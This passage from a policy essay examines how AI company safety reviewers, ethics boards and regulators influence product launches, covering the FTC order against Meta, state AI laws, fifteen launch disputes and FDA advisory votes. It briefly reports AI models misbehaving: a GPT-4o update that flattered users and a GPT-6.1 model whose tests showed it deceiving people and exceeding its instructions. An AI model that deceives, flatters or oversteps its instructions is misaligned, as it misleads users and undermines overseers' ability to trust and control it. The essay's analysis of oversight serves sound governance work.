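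The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

### The order against Facebook

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, imposed a much more detailed system on Facebook, now Meta. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken an earlier privacy order. It also accepted 20 years of supervision under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), which took effect in April 2020.

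Suppose a team at Meta wants to launch a feature that uses people's health information. Before the launch, Meta must review the privacy risks and record whether it approved the feature, approved it with conditions or rejected it. Because health information is sensitive, Meta must also write a longer statement that lists the risks, the safeguards, and any other safeguards it knew about but did not adopt, with the reason for rejecting each one.

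A compliance officer summarises these statements every quarter for Mark Zuckerberg and an outside assessor. The assessor, whom the FTC must approve, also meets quarterly with a committee of independent directors, partly without managers present. Every two years the assessor reports on the whole programme and must not rely mainly on what management says. Meta can't remove the assessor or the compliance officers unless a majority of the committee votes for it.

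Zuckerberg must personally certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. A false certification could expose him and the compliance officers to civil and criminal penalties (FTC, 2019). But he may rely solely on his own knowledge, certifications from other employees and the quarterly summaries. If a subordinate leaves a serious warning out of a summary, Zuckerberg can truthfully certify that he knew of no problem.

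The order also does not expressly forbid Meta from launching a product that reviewers rejected, though it does require safeguards against the risks the company identifies. The review clause does not require a human reviewer either, which may have left room for Meta's later plan to automate most of its risk assessments.

### How well the Facebook order worked

The evidence is mixed and mostly comes from people with a stake in the dispute. In July 2021 the first assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found "gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's programme, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The FTC alleged in 2023 that these deficiencies posed substantial risks to the public. In a letter published by EPIC, a group of advocacy organisations concluded that the order appeared to have been ineffective.

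Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) described the programme as "working well" and said the company would have invested more than $5 billion in it by the end of that year. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the FTC was relying on a two-year-old assessment, the first in a series.

The spending shows that Meta built a large programme, but not that the reviews changed any products. Protiviti's findings are better evidence, although they can also be read in the order's favour, since the FTC had required an assessor to find weaknesses. Some of the FTC's other allegations are less relevant. Its *Proposed Decision and Order* describes coding errors that let children using the Messenger Kids app talk to people their parents had not approved, but Meta had fixed those errors by July 2019, before the new review system existed.

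The FTC responded to the assessment by proposing in May 2023 to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor was satisfied with the privacy programme, according to Fortune (2023). This would have given an outside reviewer something close to a veto. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, a law firm's analysis, objected that the assessor would become "the master of all new launches". A single unresolved weakness could have held up unrelated products.

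Meta went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the settlement. An appeals court revived the company's challenge in May 2025, according to MLex's *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025). In April 2026, nearly three years after the FTC's proposal, the two sides were still arguing over whether the agency could change the order. The government was asking a judge to let the proceedings continue, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

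### When the government intervenes directly

In June 2026 the US government began to influence releases without relying on companies' own reviews. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July.

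OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that these actions amounted to a licensing system in practice.

The Commerce Department took two products off the market without having to show that Anthropic had broken its own policy. SB 53 provides for fines after a violation and gives no official the power to approve a launch. Direct intervention is far more likely than the threat of fines to stop a company determined to release a dangerous model.

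But direct government intervention gives safety staff little to use in an argument with executives. An employee can quote her company's published framework in a meeting and point out that ignoring it is illegal, but she can't quote government criteria she has never seen. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, it is also hard to tell whether officials are restricting a model for safety or political reasons.

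### Leverage, vague promises and cautious records

The case for these laws is that companies can too easily ignore their own safety bodies. In 2024, current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to change this. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, opened with their letter.

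A company's framework might require that, before any release, a committee examine tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons. If the tests are half finished a day before the head of product wants to launch, a committee member with no law to cite can only argue that launching is unwise. Under SB 53, she can tell the company's lawyers that the launch would be illegal and that the published safety summary could be too. If they ignore her, she can go to the attorney general.

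A $1 million fine would hardly deter a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, since it is 0.01% of that revenue. The law probably has more influence through company lawyers, who do not want to sign off on a violation, and through the embarrassment of a public case. It also gives a committee member a way to put pressure on her company while keeping her job, whereas Axon's advisers had to resign before the company paused its drone.

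One objection to these laws is that a company can avoid breaking promises by making fewer of them. A company risks penalties if its framework requires a committee's approval, but almost none if the framework only promises to "consider the committee's views." Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision, but SB 53 allowed the change as long as the company published a justification within 30 days.

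New York's requirement for detail may help with this problem. The European rules address it more directly because a company cannot escape them by weakening its own policy. In California, the main deterrent is that a company must publicly justify a change to its policy, which evidently does not stop a company that is willing to defend the change.

Legal duties may also make people more careful about what they write down. A written warning that a model is unsafe could become evidence, so a reviewer might raise the concern by phone or soften it. The order against Facebook requires Meta to keep documents that cast doubt on its compliance, but it lets the company withhold legally privileged material from the assessor. That gives managers a reason to involve lawyers in sensitive discussions. Executives and directors who rely on written reports could then receive a milder warning than the reviewers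 intended.

Companies had reasons to soften records before these laws existed. In 2023, Google's Jen Gennai reportedly removed two reviewers' recommendation to block Bard. Legal risk could make such edits more common, but a duty to tell the truth also makes it riskier to hide a written warning.

The laws probably help reviewers most when a company has a specific framework and is tempted to ignore it under pressure. They are much less useful against a company that takes the time to rewrite its framework. Neither state law requires a company to record who objected to a launch or why the company went ahead anyway. Legislators could borrow from the order against Facebook and require companies to record each safeguard they reject and why. Reviewers would still have no veto, but executives would have to explain their decision before the launch, when they could still change it.

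## What separates the warnings that changed a launch from those that did not

Few of the laws that now hold companies to their own reviews applied when the best-documented warnings arrived, so the outcomes depended mostly on the companies' internal arrangements. In five of the 15 cases compared in the table, the company went ahead more or less as planned: the Instagram filters, the GPT-4 test in India, Bard, GPT-4o and the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

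| Case | Safety body | Formal power | When it warned | Who could override it | Did the warning become public? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon face matching, 2019 | Ethics board | Advice | Before any product existed | Chief executive | Yes, in the board's report | Axon gave up the option |
| Instagram surgery filters, 2020 | Staff, with outside experts | Advice | During a temporary ban | Chief executive | Years later, in lawsuits | Overruled, with some limits kept |
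| Google credit scoring, 2020 | Review committee | Could refuse deals | Before the deal | Probably senior executives | A year later | Blocked |
| Microsoft voice copying, 2021 | Review panel | Approval, with conditions | Before full release | Senior leaders | Months later | Delayed and changed |
| Axon Taser drone, 2022 | Ethics board | Advice | Before development | Chief executive | Yes, and nine members resigned | Overruled, then paused |
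| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Joint safety board | Approval required | Microsoft never asked | Not disclosed | The bypass did, in 2024 | Bypassed |
| Google Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers | Advice | The month of the launch | Their manager and senior executives | After launch | Overruled; limited launch |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Safety staff | Advice | During a week of tests | OpenAI's leadership | After launch | Launched on schedule |
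| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Hands-on testers | Advice | Just before launch | OpenAI's managers | After launch | Overruled; withdrawn within days |
| Claude Opus 4, early version, 2025 | Apollo Research | Advice | Before the final version existed | Anthropic's executives | At launch | That version stayed unreleased |
| Claude Opus 4 safeguards, 2025 | Staff applying a threshold | Policy required safeguards | Before launch | The board, by changing the policy | At launch | Changed |
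| Two unnamed OpenAI models, by May 2026 | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Could halt a release | Before release | No executive | Later, in court | Delayed |
| ChatGPT adult mode, 2026 | Wellbeing council | Advice | After Altman had promised it | OpenAI's leadership | Yes, before launch | Overruled, then shelved |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Safety staff; committees' role unknown | Policy required safeguards | During development | Leadership, subject to the SSC | Yes, within a day | Delayed and changed |
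| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Safety researchers | Advice | Shortly before launch | Leadership, subject to the SSC | Yes, with the decision | Blocked |

Fifteen cases are enough to test whether a single feature can explain the outcomes, but too few to measure how much any one feature matters. Outsiders also learned of most of these cases through leaks, lawsuits or company announcements.

### A formal veto

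OpenAI's SSC had the power to halt a release, and by its chair's account it met no resistance when it asked for two delays. Google's credit-scoring committee had the power to turn down a deal and used it. The clear exception is the joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft ran GPT-4 in India without the board's required approval.

Some safety bodies changed launch decisions without having a veto. Axon's ethics board could only advise on face matching, and nothing published suggests that the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 could have stopped it by themselves. Having a veto is also useless if people can launch without asking the body that holds it.

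Even the SSC's power may work like strong advice in practice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, described that power to Fortune (2025) as an ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

### A threshold written in advance

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation well. In both cases, uncertainty about a danger named in advance was enough for the company to take extra precautions. OpenAI describes this as a general practice in its Frontier Governance Framework, saying it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

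The thresholds changed how the companies launched, but probably not whether they would. When OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026, it said it would eventually release the model (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

Thresholds also cover few dangers. OpenAI had none for flattery or emotional dependence, and Meta had none for teenagers' body image. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 because of the model's behaviour, without announcing that the model had crossed a new threshold.

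A company can also keep its strongest promises out of legally enforceable documents. Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework, which California can penalize OpenAI for breaking. Only the voluntary framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and only that framework makes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

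### A rule that nothing launches without sign-off

Google's refusal to work on credit scoring and Microsoft's restrictions on voice copying are the best evidence for sign-off rules. Google lost at least one contract and Microsoft waited more than two years, even though neither company was under public pressure over the product. No such rule backed the Bard reviewers, so their recommendation could be removed from a document without delaying the launch.

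The GPT-4 test in India is again an exception, because Microsoft did not follow the existing rule. Meta's chatbot rules are another, because staff from several departments approved passages that let chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Requiring people to read a document before they sign it doesn't ensure that they will notice a problem or object to it.

The temporary ban on Instagram's surgery filters had the same effect as a sign-off rule until Mark Zuckerberg ended it. Such rules seem to work well against hurried product teams but much less well against a chief executive who has already decided.

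### Early access to evidence

Microsoft's panel had time to work out conditions for the voice software, and Apollo tested Claude Opus 4 while Anthropic could still retrain it. By contrast, GPT-4o's testers had about a week, and OpenAI briefed its wellbeing council about three months after Sam Altman had publicly promised erotica.

Axon's ethics board had more than a year to study the Taser drone, and Axon still overruled it. Early access seems to help a body that wants a product changed, since changes are easier before the product is finished, but it does little for one that wants the company to drop the product.

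A late warning can also change a launch if it is specific. OpenAI received two warnings shortly before launches and acted only on the one about GPT-6.1. In that case, its researchers had test results showing that the model deceived people and exceeded its instructions. The other warning came from people who tried the 2025 update and could say only that it felt slightly off.

### Independence in appointment, pay and removal

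The table gives little evidence that companies listen more to independent advisers. Axon overruled outside experts on the drone, and OpenAI did the same on adult mode. The committee that blocked Google's credit-scoring deal consisted entirely of employees, as did the team that reported on GPT-6.1.

Schuett and colleagues nevertheless emphasize independence in their advice on designing ethics boards. In their conceptual paper, they set out the options, illustrate them with boards at companies such as Axon, Google and Meta, and reason about which would reduce risk, but they do not test them on a sample. They recommend that a company be able to remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of a decision the member made. They also prefer that members choose their own successors and that the board be funded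 indirectly, for several years at a time. Meta's Oversight Board, which is funded this way through a trust, gives its members three-year terms that it can renew twice.

These rules protect people from punishment for giving an unwelcome warning, but they don't give executives a new reason to follow it. Independence probably matters more once a company has overruled its advisers. Axon's board members could resign publicly because they had careers elsewhere. An employee who resigned would lose a salary, and may remember that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, whatever its reasons were.

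A company can also separate the people who review its plans from those who approve them. Paul Christiano sits on the SSC and on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He can therefore hear about the company's plans without voting on them.

### Publicity and resignation

Axon paused its drone once nine advisers had decided to resign, and OpenAI shelved adult mode within two weeks of a press report on the council's objection. Both disputes became public while the products were still unreleased. The warnings about Bard, GPT-4o and the Instagram filters became public only after people were using the products, and none of those disclosures reversed a launch.

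Some warnings worked without publicity. Google turned down the credit-scoring deal in private, and nobody outside OpenAI knew about the SSC's launch delays until Kolter testified. Resignation can work only once, because advisers who leave can't oppose later launches. When Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras in 2025, the board that had opposed it no longer existed.

### How much the company wanted the launch

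None of these six features explains the table by itself. A seventh, how much the company would lose by heeding the warning, explains much of it. Axon had no face-matching product to abandon and no finished drone. Some of OpenAI's investors doubted that adult mode was worth the trouble, and the company was already selling GPT-6 Astra when it dropped GPT-6.1. Google, by contrast, saw Bard as its answer to a threat to its whole business.

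Safety bodies have also prevailed when the company had a lot to lose. Google expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, and OpenAI said that its precautions around Astra came at "great cost". Both companies already had a rule in place. Google's committee could refuse deals, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards. The executives had accepted these rules before they knew how much they would have to give up to follow them.

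The most plausible reading is that advice is often enough when a launch matters little to the company, but a safety body needs a rule behind it when the launch matters a lot. Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and people can ignore a rule, as the GPT-4 test in India showed.

### Ethics staff inside technology companies

Research on less famous disputes supports the same conclusion. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people and about 40 hours spent at talks, conferences and webinars. Most of the interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus.

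Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly to their aims but ran into trouble when a recommendation threatened a launch date. One former ethics worker said the team could not always find a vice president to defend it when it held up a launch. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racially biased algorithms.

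The interviewees had better experiences when product teams consulted them at the design stage. Many teams came to them only after training a model, which led to a scramble before the deadline. The interviewees wanted companies to make early reviews compulsory and to let ethics staff require changes before a launch. Without that authority, they relied on persuasion. Some avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help make "a better product".

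Companies also expected numbers that staff could rarely supply. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for proof that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, but he never saw any. Zuckerberg set a similar standard for the Instagram filters. Frequent reorganisations made persuasion even harder by breaking up the relationships it depended on; the same intern had three bosses in three months.

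The sample's obvious weakness is that many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues contacted declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The study also relies on people's accounts of their own work and does not compare launches that had a review with launches that did not. But the researchers did not pick their interviewees from public scandals, so the findings suggest that cases like Bard are extreme versions of an ordinary problem.

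In a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% had made at least one recommendation that nobody implemented. An auditor with one rejected suggestion out of twenty would count toward that figure, so the share of recommendations that companies ignored could be much lower than 80%.

### How often the US drug regulator follows its advisers

Drug regulation offers a comparison with much better data. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on a medicine or medical device, it can ask a committee of outside experts for a non-binding vote. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined all 376 meetings with a vote from 2008 through 2015 and found that the FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases.

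That 22% is not the rate at which the FDA overrode warnings. In three quarters of the disagreements the agency was stricter than its advisers, and in only one quarter was it more lenient:

0.22 × 0.25 = 0.055

So the FDA was more lenient than its advisers in roughly 21 of the 376 cases, or about 5.5%. It must have overridden a larger share of the negative votes, because many of the votes were favourable.

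*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings held between 2010 and 2021. Committees voted against 66 new drugs, and a year later the FDA had still not approved 58 of them, or 88%. By November 2022, however, the agency had approved 20 of the 60 drugs that had received a negative vote and no later positive one. Approval took a median of 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. Some companies probably had better evidence by then, so a late approval does not always mean that the FDA rejected the advice.

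Few advisory councils at AI companies could claim such a record, although the FDA's committees have no more formal power. One likely reason is that the FDA committees' votes are public. The law requires open meetings, so everyone knows the count before the agency acts. A drug also stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and the agency then has to defend a decision that anyone can compare with the vote. The agency can cite the vote in its support when it agrees with a committee. Its reputation suffered in the controversy that followed its approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, which its advisers had opposed almost unanimously.

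Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed more often with divided committees, which suggests that a lopsided vote is harder to reject. They found no association between media coverage of a meeting and whether the FDA disagreed with the committee. That counts somewhat against publicity as the cause, but it can't settle the matter, because the votes were public whether or not reporters wrote about them.

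Daval and colleagues point out that advisers might be good at predicting what the FDA was going to do anyway, or that the agency might set up committees to get the answer it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* partly tests the second possibility. Half of the participants at 88 meetings from 2017 to 2021 were temporary appointees, whom an agency could in theory choose for their views. Their recommendations matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

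The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. It held 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 but 18 in 2021. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the agency held seven advisory meetings in 2025 and went against the committee after three of them, compared with a rate of 16% from 2020 to 2024. Seven meetings are too few to prove a trend, and one of the three disagreements was a rejection after a favourable vote.

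In September 2025 the FDA decided to phase out advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. George Tidmarsh, a senior FDA official, argued that the meetings mainly let the public see how the agency worked, and that publishing its rejection letters could achieve much the same, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the agency was under pressure to pause publication of those letters too. The committees resumed meeting that year after a nine-month gap, and in July one of them concluded that Capricor had not proved the benefits of a cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*).

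The comparison with AI companies is imperfect, mainly because the FDA's advisers speak to a regulator that doesn't sell drugs, while OpenAI's wellbeing council spoke to the company that hoped to profit from adult mode. An AI company's executives are in effect both the drugmaker and the regulator. Drug committees also have clinical trials to examine and months to do it. The 22% figure therefore can't predict how often an AI company would follow a council that voted in public. Jackson's proposal, under which governments would decide whether a model is safe enough to release, would be closer to the FDA's system.

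### For and against a veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI all overruled advisers or staff when a chief executive badly wanted to launch. Good evidence, early access and independence did not reliably prevent this. That record is the best argument for a veto, which is the only one of these powers that does not depend on persuading the person who wants the launch.

One argument against deferring to safety bodies is that their expertise is narrow. The psychologists on OpenAI's council could judge whether erotic chat would make people dependent, but they were not especially qualified to weigh that against adults' freedom or the risk that users would move to a less careful company. Adding people who know the industry brings conflicts of interest, but excluding them can leave a body without expertise it needs. The FDA limited drug company employees' participation in its committees in 2025, and a specialist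 quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* said that stricter rules may have reduced the agency's access to specialised expertise.

A body with a veto may also become too cautious, because the public will blame it for approving a harmful product but seldom for blocking a useful one. The FDA's record is consistent with this. The agency has to answer for its approvals, and it was usually stricter than its advisers when they disagreed.

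A veto can make it less clear who is responsible for a launch. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. If a harmful product gets through, the chief executive can point to the board's approval, and the board can reply that it saw only what the company showed it. Schuett and colleagues note that a company might bias that information, for instance by burying an important fact in a long document.

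The most serious objection to making a panel's advice binding is that it gives the company a strong motive to fill the panel with agreeable people. Critics of the FDA's recent "expert panels", quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, wrote that these seemed "engineered to give the appearance of a true advisory committee" while letting the agency avoid a recommendation it could not predict. Outsiders may struggle to tell when a panel has been chosen this way. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) that the policies for judging conflicts of interest on the agency's regular committees needed more transparency.

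These objections are convincing against giving an outside council a veto over every product, but weaker against a board committee that, like the SSC, can halt a release over a few severe dangers. Directors already share responsibility for the company, and the state agreements make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly. OpenAI's directors could still choose timid colleagues to sit on it.

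### Overrides that somebody has to sign

A company can make a warning hard to override without making it binding. Schuett and colleagues suggest that directors could overrule an ethics board only with a majority at least as large as the ethics board's own. Axon's ethics board opposed the drone by eight votes to four, a two-thirds majority, so under this rule, on a board of nine directors, six would have had to vote for the project. A unanimous ethics board could be overruled only by all nine. The rule makes warnings harder to override when the advisers are more confident, but it achieves little if the directors always side with the chief executive.

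Another option is a written, published override. The reviewers send their objection, unedited, to the executive who decides and to a board committee. The product can then launch only if the executive signs a statement answering the objection. The company publishes both documents at launch, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

This rule would have made the most difference to Bard. Jen Gennai could not have removed the reviewers' recommendation, and a senior executive would have had to explain in public why Google was rejecting it. OpenAI would have had to answer its council's argument about emotional dependence before it could launch adult mode. Zuckerberg might well have signed an override for the Instagram filters, since he later defended the decision in court, but parents would have learned of the experts' concerns in 2020. The rule would not have stopped the test in India,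 where nobody asked for a review. OpenAI would have needed a technical lock that kept GPT-4 unavailable until the joint board approved it.

The written justifications that OpenAI prepares under its Frontier Governance Framework list foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning might no longer hold, so staff know when to reopen the decision. But the framework does not require OpenAI to publish these justifications or to answer an objection from its Safety Advisory Group.

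The FDA's experience also suggests that a company needs a rule on when it must consult the safety body and a firm duty to publish documents. Otherwise, executives who dislike the advice can stop asking for it, and the company can stop releasing documents when they become inconvenient.

Some executives would sign bland statements drafted by lawyers, but even those would record who made the decision and when, and journalists or a court could later compare them with what happened. The requirement need not create much paperwork, because an executive would have to write a statement only when the company wanted to launch despite reviewers' objections.
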